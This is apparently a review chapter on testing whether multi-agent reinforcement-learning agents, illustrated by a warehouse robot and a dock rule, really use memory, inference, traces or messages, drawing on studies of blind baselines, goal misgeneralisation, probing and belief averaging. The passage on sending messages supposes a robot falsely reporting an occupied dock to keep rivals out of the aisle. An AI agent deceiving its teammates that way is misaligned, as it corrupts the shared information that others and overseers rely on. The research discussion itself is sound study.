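The weakest baseline is a constant action, such as always going. A blind agent can be a much stronger baseline because it can still learn from its rewards, and in a team it can learn a fixed routine that its partners come to expect.

Tessera and colleagues showed this with a prediction game for four learning agents. At each step, an agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses an action and predicts what all the others will do. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are right, so the game seems to require the agents to watch one another. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry memory between steps, scored 9.97. Blind recurrent agents, which received no observations and no record of their own past actions, scored 8.94. Blind agents without memory scored 9.23.

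The agents had all come to follow the same simple patterns of action, which made them easy to predict. Even for sighted agents, the mutual information between observations and actions was low. Without the comparison with blind agents, the score of 9.97 would have looked like evidence that the team had learned to interpret its members' behaviour.

The problem also occurs in established benchmarks. In MABrax, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body and must move it forward. Tessera and colleagues found that blind agents still earned non-trivial rewards in some versions of the task.

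Test designers can choose situations in which ignoring the norm always breaks it. In Li and colleagues' NormGym, a scripted planner that ignores the norm and takes the shortest path completes every task but breaks the norm in every test episode. The researchers also added an irrelevant habit to the other agents' behaviour to check for mere imitation. In the warehouse, an experimenter could have the dock occupied in half of the test episodes, so that always going and always waiting would each score 50%.

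### Changing the dock but not the view

In a simulator, an experimenter can save the state just before the robot decides, switch the dock from free to occupied, and run the decision again. If the robot's whole history stays the same, its probability of waiting can't change. A change would mean something is wrong with the experiment, such as a bug that puts the dock's state into the robot's input.

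The more informative version of the test fixes only the current observation. The experimenter varies whether the dock is occupied at the start of each episode, lets the robot drive past it, and compares episodes that end with the same view of the aisle. If the robot waits more often when the dock is occupied, it must be using something from earlier in the episode. The robot in the 200-episode example would fail this test, because everything it uses is in view when it decides.

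### Separating the cue from the dock

Next, the experimenter can make the cue unreliable. If the queue appears at random, in the same share of episodes as before (38%), the robot from the example conforms only 58.6% of the time, the same as when its actions were shuffled. If the cue is reversed, appearing in 20% of episodes with an occupied dock and 80% of those with a free one, the robot's rate falls to 32.5%. A robot that relied only on a memory of the dock would keep its original score in both tests.

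A large fall shows that the robot depends on the queue, but not that it learned badly. If the queue was its only source of information, depending on it was the best the robot could do. It is more worrying if the robot had better information, such as a memory of the dock, but learned to use the queue because the two nearly always agreed in training.

Machine-learning researchers use the term shortcut learning when a system relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A related failure in reinforcement learning is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so "go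 to the corner" was a proxy goal that earned nearly the same reward as "go to the cheese".

Researchers varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was away from its usual place. With standard training, the mouse tended to learn the proxy goal unless these mazes made up about 10% of the total. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. So a few counterexamples in training don't guarantee that an agent learns the intended rule, and the number needed varies by task.

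According to the paper's theory, this happens because training never finds a perfect policy, only one whose average reward is within some tolerance ε of the best. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always follows the proxy can still fall within that tolerance, as long as the situations that separate the proxy from the true goal make up no more than a share ε of training. In the warehouse, a robot that relies on queues could count as nearly optimal if queues were misleading in only one episode in a thousand.

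Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training more often on situations with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so it trains on more of those mazes. In the corner task, this worked even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. It worked less well in a harder task with keys and chests, where the method had trouble estimating the best possible reward. For agents with a partial view, the guarantee must allow for regret that no policy could avoid. Otherwise the robot would keep training on episodes in which its observations gave it no information about the dock.

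Nobody can yet reliably predict which goal a trained agent will pursue in a new situation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how well an agent's training history can predict this.

### Erasing memory

A robot might pass the dock early in its trip and still wait correctly at the aisle several minutes later. To find out whether it remembers the dock, the experimenter can clear its memory just before it decides. If its conformity falls to the level that the current view allows, memory was supplying the rest. (Clearing a network's memory can also put it in a state it never met in training, so the experimenter should check that it can still drive normally.)

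If clearing the memory makes no difference, the robot may have stored the information somewhere else. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals the agent should visit, then disappears. The agent could remember the signal, but it learns to take one path after green and another after purple, and can then infer the correct goal from its location. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the correlation it relies on.

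They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from recent experience, could no longer choose the correct goal. A robot could rely on its path in the same way, by taking the left lane whenever it sees an occupied dock and waiting whenever it reaches the aisle from the left. It would follow the rule until roadworks sent it down the other lane.

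Agents coped better with the ice when they trained on broader experience. Agents trained with DQN, which reuses stored experience from earlier policies, coped when they had 100,000 stored steps but did worse with only the last 10,000. PPO agents also coped if random actions replaced 20% of their choices in training. *Bad Habits* does not offer a general solution, and researchers have continued to look for one in later work such as *Breaking Habits* (2025).

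Clearing a trained robot's memory shows whether that robot uses it. To find out whether the task requires memory at all, researchers train a second agent without one. In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues made this comparison on three benchmarks:

- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to rely on their partners' clues. Agents without a memory did almost as well as agents with one. Both relied on their observations, which included the whole discard pile and so recorded much of the game's history.
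- In MABrax, agents without a memory did better than agents with one. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the current positions and speeds of the joints already determine the best movement.
- In SMAX, a simplified version of the combat game StarCraft, they used maps designed to hide important information, and memory helped by a large margin. Even so, the mutual information between observations and actions was only about 22% of its maximum, compared with 69% in Hanabi.

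*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by much the same team, found that memory significantly improved the score in 16 of 37 scenarios. Yet in all 37, adding the agents' histories to their current observations improved predictions of their actions. An agent can thus carry information forward without gaining anything from it. The evidence for history dependence is weaker than the evidence on scores, because the audit counted a measurement as meaningful if it exceeded the average from shuffled data, which pure noise would do about half the time.

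These results show that a high score on many popular benchmarks is poor evidence that agents use memory, but not that agents can't use it.

### Replacing partners

A cue can also come from a partner's habits. In the prediction game, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four trained agents with agents that followed fixed policies, and the scores of all four types of team fell by about half.

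| Type of agent | With the original partners | With two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The sighted recurrent agents could see some of what their new partners were doing, but they scored only slightly higher than the blind ones, a difference within the margin of error. They had learned what their old partners usually did rather than how to find out what a current partner was doing.

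Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two scripted partners, whose cycles of actions began at random points, so no fixed set of predictions could work. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, agents without a memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between observations and actions was much higher than before. The same kind of network was therefore able to use its observations, but learned to do so only when fixed predictions would not work.

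For the dock rule, the partners to replace are the robots that form the queue. If the replacements queue for another reason, such as recharging, a robot that treats every queue as a sign that the dock is occupied will wait when it should go.

This test can also be run without scripted partners. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains many policies separately and records the score of every pairing in a cross-play matrix. Policies that do well with partners from their own group and badly with outsiders are following a convention. In the warehouse, this would show whether robots trained in one building can interpret the behaviour of robots trained in another.

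In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to work in a simulated kitchen with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agents could tell a partner which job to do. Agents trained with many different partners did better with new ones than agents trained with a single partner, and they gave the new partners more of the jobs those partners were fast at.

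In a 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues tried to measure a partner's influence directly. They used "private information flow", which is the information that one agent's history gives about another agent's action beyond what the second agent's own history gives. This quantity must be zero if the measurement accounts for the second agent's complete history and that agent's randomness is private, for the same reason that the robot's action gives no further information about the dock once the robot's history is fixed. Tessera and colleagues nevertheless measured values above the shuffled baseline in 26 of the 37 scenarios.

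This is probably because the audit had to approximate each history, using the network's memory or a short window of recent steps, and then estimate the information from limited data. Anything this misses can look like a flow of private information. Shuffling doesn't fully correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history.

The measure still responds to real differences between tasks. It flagged only one of five layouts in the first version of the cooking game Overcooked, where agents see everything, and nine of eleven in the second version, which hides information from teammates. A positive result suggests that agents' behaviour is related, but it does not prove that one agent acts on what only another can see. Tessera and colleagues note that their measures are statistical, not causal.

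### New layouts

A robot may have learned to associate the rule with particular places, for example "wait at the third shelf on busy mornings". Moving the shelves or starting the robot somewhere unusual breaks such associations.

In another of Suau and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. In training it always started at the key's end, so whenever it was near the door, it already had the key. When the researchers started it near the door instead, it behaved as if it had the key. Adding random noise during training did not solve the problem in this task.

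NormGym tests each learned norm both on the layout where the agent learned it and on a new one. Claude Opus 5, the strongest language model tested, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on familiar layouts and 51.3% on new ones. Agents trained with DQN from images did much worse on new layouts. On norms about where agents may go, their success rate fell from 44.4% to 8.3%, which suggests they had mostly learned which squares to avoid.

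A new layout changes many things at once, so a failure doesn't show which cue was responsible. The robot may also have got lost. Measuring deliveries separately helps check for this, because a robot that still delivers well but no longer waits at the right times can still drive and has stopped following the rule.

### Looking inside the network

Two robots can behave identically for different reasons. Researchers therefore also train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact, such as the state of the dock, from a network's internal activity.

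A probe needs its own baselines. If the robot's network encodes only the queue, a probe could still predict the state of the dock correctly in 80% of the 200 episodes, even though the robot has no other information about the dock. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles this by training a second set of probes on the agent's observations alone. Probing gives evidence that the network has computed something only when the probes on the network can decode it and the probes on the observations can't.

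In the kitchen experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues used probes to read a partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, before the agent had observed its partner, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data. They improved as the episode went on, as expected if the agent was learning about its partner. The probes did much worse on agents that couldn't influence what their partners did and so had less use for the information.

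Truly hidden facts can be hard to recover. *SkyNet* (2026) reports probes on a card-playing agent trained with extra objectives meant to help it represent hidden information. The probes explained about 8% of the variation in the total of the agent's own hidden cards and 17% for its opponent's. Probes could not recover either total from an agent trained without these objectives.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether a good score means that an agent has learned a hidden condition. The agent and a random process take turns adding symbols to a sequence, and each symbol updates the state of a hidden machine. The agent earns a reward if the machine ends in the right state, which in one version means that the sequence contains an even number of 1s. The agent sees every symbol, so it could always work out the state, and any failure to do so is a failure of learning.

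Allchin's probes failed to recover the hidden state reliably for 106 of 153 randomly generated machines. Most of the agents on these machines also scored poorly, and only two earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. High scores without the hidden state were therefore rare, whereas in the prediction game blind agents did nearly as well as sighted ones. This may be because Allchin's agents had no partners with whom to form a convention, and because he had removed every task that random play could solve. How often a high score is misleading depends on how many ways there are to score well without the hidden state.

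Even a successful probe shows only that information is present. To show that behaviour depends on it, researchers have to alter it, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains. Allchin edited the networks' activity to represent a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Seven agents with extra training to predict the state switched in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% after a random edit of the same size. Five agents without the extra training switched in 4–47% of cases, and two of them did so no more often than after random edits, which gave no sign that they used the state their networks contained.

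For the dock, the experimenter would change the network's representation from "free" to "occupied" and see whether the robot waits. The experimenter then has to run the rest of the episode from that point. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in multi-agent play, one altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend. If one robot waits, others may queue behind it, and the queue then becomes a cue for the other robots.

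### Conformity that the environment produces

A robot could pass all of these tests without following a norm. Suppose trucks at the dock always leave pallets across the aisle, so a robot that enters while the dock is occupied gets stuck. Every robot would learn to find out whether the dock is occupied and to wait if it is, even if the warehouse had no rule.

Anagnou and Salge use the term environmental scaffolding for cases where the environment leads agents to behave alike. In their example, all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water source because there is nowhere else to drink, not because any of them would object to a different choice. The same is true of agents that each learn separately what works best in a fixed environment.

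A pattern is socially maintained if individuals keep to it because of how others react when they do or don't. This requires each agent to have something at stake that the others can help or harm. Anagnou and Salge's test is to remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and see whether the pattern disappears. If it survives, it may still be a norm that the community once enforced and its members have since internalised.

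A trained robot that has stopped learning will keep waiting after the sanctions end, simply because its policy no longer changes. For this test, the experimenter therefore has to either let the robots keep learning without sanctions or train a second group that never had them.

Social pressure can also push every group to the same result. High-speed trading firms all race to be faster because their rivals do, and no market settles on a slower pace. Anagnou and Salge therefore add the condition that similar groups can end up with different patterns. Robots might meet this condition if the robot at the aisle learned to give way in some training runs and the robot at the dock learned to do so in others.

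This definition is narrower than ordinary usage. If the warehouse's software deducts points for entering at the wrong time, no robot is sanctioning another, so the resulting behaviour would not count as a norm. Most people would still say that the robots had learned a rule. In many real cases, conformity depends partly on sanctions and partly on the surroundings. On a ski hill, the layout of the runs makes it easiest to stay within bounds, and the ski patrol penalises skiers who leave them. Removing the patrol would show how much of the conformity depended on it.

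## Can memory, inference and messages reveal a distant condition?

The robot at the aisle can learn about the dock by remembering an earlier visit, watching another robot whose behaviour depends on the dock, finding a trace that another robot left, or receiving a message. Information from these sources is usually old, so its value depends partly on how quickly the dock changes.

### Remembering an earlier visit

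Suppose the robot passes the dock, sees that it is occupied and reaches the aisle ten steps later. To use this information in the aisle, the robot must remember it for ten steps in which its sensors show nothing relevant. Ideally, it would maintain a belief state, the probability of each possible state of the world given its whole local history. For the dock rule, it needs only the probability that the dock is occupied.

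At every step, the robot updates this probability by first allowing for the chance that the dock has changed, then using Bayes' rule to account for any new observation. For example, suppose the dock is busier than before, occupied half the time, and switches between occupied and free with probability 0.02 per step. Ten steps after the robot saw an occupied dock, the probability that the dock is occupied has fallen from 100% to 83%. If the robot now sees a queue, a cue that is right 90% of the time, the probability rises to 98%. If it sees no queue, the probability falls to 36%, so the robot should go.

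An agent acting alone can discard the rest of its history without loss once it has the belief state. (In a team, it may also need to keep track of what its teammates have seen.) But Bayes' rule requires probabilities that a learning agent usually doesn't have. Most learners use a recurrent network instead, which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The two updates have the same form:

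belief: *bₜ* = *f*(*bₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*)

hidden state: *hₜ* = *u*(*hₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*)

Bayes' rule determines *f*, whereas training adjusts *u* to earn reward. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tests whether this training leads to something like a belief state. In one task, the agent's first observation shows which way to turn at the junction at the end of a corridor 50 or 100 cells long. The agent must remember the direction until it gets there, much as the robot must remember the dock.

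As the agents' scores rose, their hidden states carried more information about the correct belief. In the 50-cell corridor, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.7, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. But most of those bits concern the agent's position and only one concerns the turn, so the reward is better evidence than the bit count that the networks remembered the first observation. In the 100-cell corridor, two of the five types of network struggled to earn the maximum.

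Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that had no effect on the reward, and information about them faded from the hidden state during training. A robot is therefore likely to retain what it saw at the dock only if the dock affects its reward.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent memory that stores the agent's estimate separately from its uncertainty. A single probability expresses both for a dock with two states, but an agent tracking a shared stock needs to distinguish "about 500, give or take 10" from "about 500, give or take 400".

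### How quickly information goes stale

If the dock is occupied half the time and switches with probability *q* at each step, a report that was correct when made is still right *n* steps later with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2*q*)ⁿ

The accuracy falls towards 50% rather than zero because a second switch makes the report right again. A report's age is at least the distance it has travelled divided by its speed. The table uses *q* = 0.02.

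| Age of report (steps) | Probability that it is right | Distance at 1 cell per step | Distance at 3 cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 5 cells | 15 cells |
| 10 | 83% | 10 cells | 30 cells |
| 30 | 65% | 30 cells | 90 cells |
| 50 | 56% | 50 cells | 150 cells |

If the aisle is 30 cells from the dock, a robot that drives from the dock at one cell per step arrives with information that is right 65% of the time. A message that travels three times as fast is right 83% of the time. If the dock switched less often, with probability 0.002 per step, the robot's information would be right 94% of the time.

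An old report about the original dock, which is occupied 30% of the time, can become useless. Suppose the dock fills with probability 0.012 per step when free and empties with probability 0.028 per step when occupied. Ten steps after a report that it is occupied, the probability that it is occupied is 77%. After 31 steps the probability is just under 50%, so a robot facing equal penalties should go, as it would have done with no report.

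A robot that must never break a ban needs to know that the dock is free when it enters, and even a report one step old may be wrong. A reservation avoids this problem. If the dock's controller guarantees that the dock will stay free for the next 30 steps, its message remains true for that long.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Recurrent memory can hold much more than the state of one dock. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. The agents had no camera or collision sensor, but they could sense their own position and heading, so they were not blind in the strict sense used earlier.

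The agents with memory reached the goal in 95% of episodes, while those without it almost never did. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by copying an agent's final memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's routes were 13 percentage points more efficient than those of similar agents that started with an empty memory. Another network could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan overlapped with the true one by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent.

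The agents tended to forget detours that had not helped them reach the goal. A robot that saw the dock only on a detour might forget it too, unless training rewarded it for remembering. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, and suspect that maps form only when the training task has no easier solution. That would fit the benchmark results in which agents scored well without using their memory.

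Later studies have found useful memories in other tasks:

- In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), recurrent agents searched for food and later returned to remembered patches by direct routes, although nobody gave them a list of locations.
- In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents kept their memory each time they went back to the start of a maze, and their routes became shorter over repeated trials.
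- In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone needed memory to progress to the final stage of training, with ten other aircraft. Its hidden state held information that was no longer in its current observation.

Ordinary recurrent networks still have trouble combining a stream of views into a consistent map, as *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. They lose information partly because of how they update their memory. Many multiply each stored number by a factor and then add new information, according to research summarised in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026). With a factor of 0.99, only 5% of a stored number remains after 300 steps. The legged robots in that paper therefore have an additional memory organised by location.

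An explicit map can also help language models. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents explore images of handwritten digits piece by piece. Gemini 3.6 Flash's revisit rate was 16.3% when it kept text notes and 6.1% when it kept a grid map. But Claude Fable 5 found fewer of the pen strokes with a map (76.8%) than with text notes (80.5%).

### Inferring the condition from other robots

A robot that has never been near the dock can learn about it by watching a robot that has. Suppose robot B sees the dock, drives to the aisle and either enters or turns away. If B turns away 90% of the time when the dock is occupied and 10% of the time when it is free, B's choice gives robot A as much information about the dock as the queue does. To use that information, A must have learned how B's choices depend on the dock.

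This inference fails if B turns away for another reason, such as a low battery. It also doesn't reveal how confident B is, because B may enter whether it is 95% or only 55% sure that the dock is free.

Decentralised learning makes this inference harder because B's behaviour changes while A is learning from it. Early in training, B may turn away at random, so A learns to ignore it. Once B has learned the dock rule, its choices become informative and A has to learn to use them. If B's policy changes again, A's inference may become wrong even though the dock has not changed.

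### Reconstructing what is out of view

Some recent methods infer the whole state of the world instead of a single fact. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that one local view is usually consistent with many global states. A network trained to give one best guess may average these into a state that could never occur, such as a half-occupied dock. GlobeDiff instead uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in five steps, guided by the available observations, to produce a plausible global state.

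GlobeDiff and the agents' policies learn from the true global state during training, but during execution each agent acts on a state that GlobeDiff has generated. Yang and colleagues tested it on two versions of a StarCraft combat benchmark. In the first, each agent gives the model its own last few observations. In the second, the model takes the current observations of all agents, so the agents must communicate at every step.

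Yang and colleagues made the benchmark harder by hiding the enemies' types and health, because cutting the agents' sight range from 9 to 3 had lowered the win rate of MAPPO, a standard method, by only 3 percentage points. On one map where agents used only their own observations, GlobeDiff won 47% of games and MAPPO won 12%. On a map with shared observations, GlobeDiff won 38% and MAPPO won 21%. A version of MAPPO with about as many parameters as GlobeDiff won only 1% on the first map and 24% on the second, so GlobeDiff's advantage does not come from size alone.

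GlobeDiff can't reveal the state of the dock if the observations carry no information about it. Yang and colleagues' limit on the model's error includes the variance of the true state given the observations, which better training can't remove. Acting on a single generated state can reduce conformity. With the original dock and no cue, an accurate model generates an occupied dock 30% of the time. A robot that treats each generated state as true then conforms 58% of the time, the same as one that copies a teacher who can see the dock, while a robot that always goes conforms 70% of the time. The robot could close this gap by generating many states and acting on the most common state of the dock.

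In *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), each agent has a world model, a network that summarises the agent's local history and predicts an embedding, or compressed representation, of what it will observe next. This approach does not reconstruct the global state.

During training, a joint predictor uses the summaries and actions of all agents to predict the embedding of each agent's next observation. The agents practise in imagined futures built from these predictions, while a central critic evaluates them using all agents' summaries. During execution, each agent uses only its own history, without the joint predictor or the critic. A robot trained this way would have practised with other robots reacting realistically, but at the aisle it would still depend on its own cues about the dock.

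Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with four other methods on eight StarCraft maps, using only 100,000 to 400,000 steps of experience. It had or tied for the highest average win rate on four maps. On the hardest, it won 66% of games, compared with 50% for DMAWM, another method with a world model, and 0% for MAPPO. It did worse on a map where agents must repeatedly approach, hit and retreat, winning 74% to DMAWM's 96%. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that these sequences last longer than the imagined futures in training.

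GlobeDiff and MA-JEPA both use information from all agents in training, so neither is decentralised learning in the strict sense. Once trained, MA-JEPA agents can act without communicating, and so can GlobeDiff agents in the version that uses only each agent's own observations.

### Reading traces in the environment

Stigmergy is indirect communication through changes to the environment, such as ants' scent trails. In *Stigmergic optimal transport*, Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026) describe the altered environment as a distributed memory that links the actions of individuals across space and time.

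Suppose a robot sees that the dock is occupied, drives 20 steps to the aisle and leaves a mark there. The mark loses 10% of its remaining strength at each step. A second robot that finds it at 35% of its original strength can infer that the mark is ten steps old. The information about the dock is 30 steps old, so for the busier dock it is right 65% of the time.

A mark that fades too slowly keeps robots waiting after the dock is free, and one that fades too quickly disappears before other robots read it. If several robots renew the mark, robots can no longer tell its age from its strength.

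Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained simulated robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, a setting similar to the aisle and dock. Each robot leaves virtual marks that record its presence, whether it is carrying a pellet and what it is doing, and sees only the marks in neighbouring cells. Up to eight robots could coordinate using the marks, whereas MADDPG, a method with centralised training, failed with more than two. The robots learned to divide the work unevenly, which reduced congestion.

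This is much closer to decentralised learning, because each robot trains its own policy without access to the global state or the others' actions. However, the robots follow a shared training schedule, joining gradually and updating their policies one at a time. A real warehouse would also need somewhere to store the virtual marks, such as a server or tags in the floor.

Traces are useful only to agents that can interpret them. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Khushiyant (2025) compared simulated foragers that followed hand-written rules. Those with only a memory scored 1,564, those with only traces 910, and those with neither 927. This is partly because traces in the model work largely by adjusting an agent's memories. The comparison also exaggerates the value of memory, since agents that moved at random scored 1,117, more than those with neither memory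 nor traces. When there was more than about one agent per five cells, traces outperformed memory by 36–41% on a combined score, although agents with traces collected food less efficiently.

*Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) reports that trails can't guide ants with very poor sensing and very random movement, whatever policy controls the agents that lay the trails.

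A robot must also learn to leave useful traces, even when it won't use them itself. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which some agents start earlier than others. The early agents must learn what information to gather, and the later ones how to use it. With only a shared reward, an early agent gets feedback only after a later agent has acted on the information, so Qiao and colleagues add a separate training signal for each role. Across 60 comparisons, including tasks in the RWARE warehouse, this raised task completion by 14.1% on average. The agents need no extra messages during execution, but training requires prior knowledge of the task, such as how reliable an inspection is.

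### Sending messages

A robot parked beside the dock could send its observation to robots in the aisle. If the robots have no shared signaling code, they have to learn one from rewards. At first, the sender's signals are random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. While the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative. A shared reward gives both robots an incentive to start communicating, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If each robot earns rewards only for its own deliveries, a sender may benefit from falsely reporting an occupied dock to keep others out of the aisle.

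More information doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues gave MAPPO policies the observations of all agents, the policies did worse on some maps than policies given only their own agent's observations. GlobeDiff did better with the same shared observations, which suggests that the difficulty was in extracting the relevant information.

Agents can instead exchange beliefs. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, developed a method in which each agent updates its belief from its own observation and then averages it with its neighbours' beliefs. For the dock, let ℓⱼ be robot *j*'s log-odds that the dock is occupied, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it is occupied divided by the probability that it is free. Robot *k*'s new log-odds are

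ℓₖ = Σⱼ *cⱼₖ* [(1 − σ)ℓⱼ + *eⱼ*]

Here *eⱼ* is the evidence in robot *j*'s latest observation, *cⱼₖ* is the weight that robot *k* gives robot *j*, and the weights add up to 1. The number σ controls how quickly the robots discount old evidence.

Information crosses one link of the network per step, so information about the dock takes at least ten steps to reach a robot ten links away. The method therefore needs a world that changes slowly. If changes happen at a rate proportional to ε, the upper bound on the long-run error rate is roughly proportional to ε log(1/ε), which shrinks towards zero as ε does. For faster changes, agents can exchange beliefs several times per step, though this takes more computation. In simulations, agents using the method performed almost as well as agents that could see the true state.

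The agents learn without a central trainer, but they exchange value estimates as well as beliefs, and they must know in advance how likely each observation is in each state.

Before acting, each agent also replaces its belief with the single most likely state, which simplifies the proofs but discards the uncertainty. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for entering the dock when it is occupied and 1 point for waiting when it is free. The robot should then wait whenever the dock is more than one-third likely to be occupied. If the probability is 40%, a robot that acts on the most likely state will enter instead.

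### How copying spreads a false belief

Suppose robots reach the aisle one after another. Each can see what the earlier robots did and has a private cue that is right 70% of the time. The dock is equally likely to be occupied or free and does not change while they arrive. If the first two robots wait, the third can infer that both of their cues indicated an occupied dock. Those two cues outweigh its own, so it waits even if its own cue indicates a free dock.

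Other robots therefore can't infer the third robot's cue from its action, and every later robot faces the same choice. Economists call this an information cascade. If robots follow their own cue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line copies the wrong action about 16% of the time, and adding more robots doesn't lower that rate. A majority vote among 21 private cues would be wrong only 3% of the time. The waiting robots also form a queue, which may mislead others elsewhere in the warehouse.

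Robots that exchange beliefs instead of watching actions can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose robot A sees a queue and tells robots B and C that it is 90% sure the dock is occupied. B and C adopt this belief and later report it back. If A treats the two reports as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 99.9%, even though all three beliefs come from A's one sighting of the queue. Gossip about a trader's reputation can inflate confidence in the same way.

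Zhaikhan and colleagues' averaging prevents this inflation, because three robots that are each 90% sure remain 90% sure after they average. But averaging also dilutes good evidence. If A is 90% sure and the other two have no information, an equal average leaves all three only 68% sure. Further observations can raise that figure, and discounting old evidence lets a mistaken belief fade.

Averaging log-odds is dangerous when a robot assigns a probability of zero, because the averaging is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, each raised to a power, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If a robot with a faulty sensor gives "free" a probability of zero, its neighbours' probabilities also become zero, then those of their neighbours, and no later evidence can raise them. Zhaikhan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no single observation is conclusive, so even a robot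 looking directly at the dock would have to report slightly less than complete certainty.

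## Can a visible signal stand in for a distant condition?

The warehouse operator could hang a light over the aisle entrance and wire it to a sensor at the dock, so that it shows red when the dock is occupied and green when the dock is free. The robot can then follow a different rule, "wait at red, go at green", as drivers do at a crossroads. This rule's trigger is local, because the robot can see the light when it decides.

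With the light, whoever installs and maintains the sensor has the job of finding out about the dock, rather than the robot. A robot that always obeys a light that is right 95% of the time conforms to the dock rule 95% of the time. But a robot rewarded only for its own deliveries also needs a reason to obey, because every red light delays it.

### When it pays to obey a light

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses this problem with a standard game. Two cars approach a crossing from different roads, and each driver chooses to stop or go. The payoffs below are for one case of the game. Each entry is what a driver earns for the action in that row.

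| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 4 | 0 |

Each driver would rather go if the other stops, and stop if the other goes. Without a light, they have no way to settle who goes. They could each go half the time at random, but then they would crash a quarter of the time. Stopping would earn 2 on average (half of 3 plus half of 1), and so would going (half of 4). Neither driver could gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

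Now suppose a light always shows green to exactly one driver, chosen at random. A driver who sees red can infer that the other has green and will go, so stopping earns 1 and going earns 0. A driver who sees green can infer that the other will stop, so going earns 4 and stopping earns 3. Both do best by obeying the light, so they never crash and each earns 2.5 on average.

This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. It consists of a source of signals and a policy for each player. After any signal, a player must expect to earn at least as much by following the policy as by taking any other action, assuming that the other player follows theirs. If *o* is a player's own signal, *o*′ the other player's, π and π′ their policies and *r* the payoff, then for every signal *o* and every alternative action *a*:

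Σₒ′ P(*o*′ | *o*) *r*(π(*o*), π′(*o*′)) ≥ Σₒ′ P(*o*′ | *o*) *r*(*a*, π′(*o*′))

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

A light can raise the average payoff per driver above 2.5 by sometimes showing red to both drivers, because they earn 3 each when both stop. If this happens too often, though, a driver who sees red will go, gambling that the other has red too. The table compares several lights.

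| Light | Both red | One green | Both green | Average payoff if both obey | Does obeying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one green | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Some double reds | 33% | 67% | 0% | 2.67 | Just |
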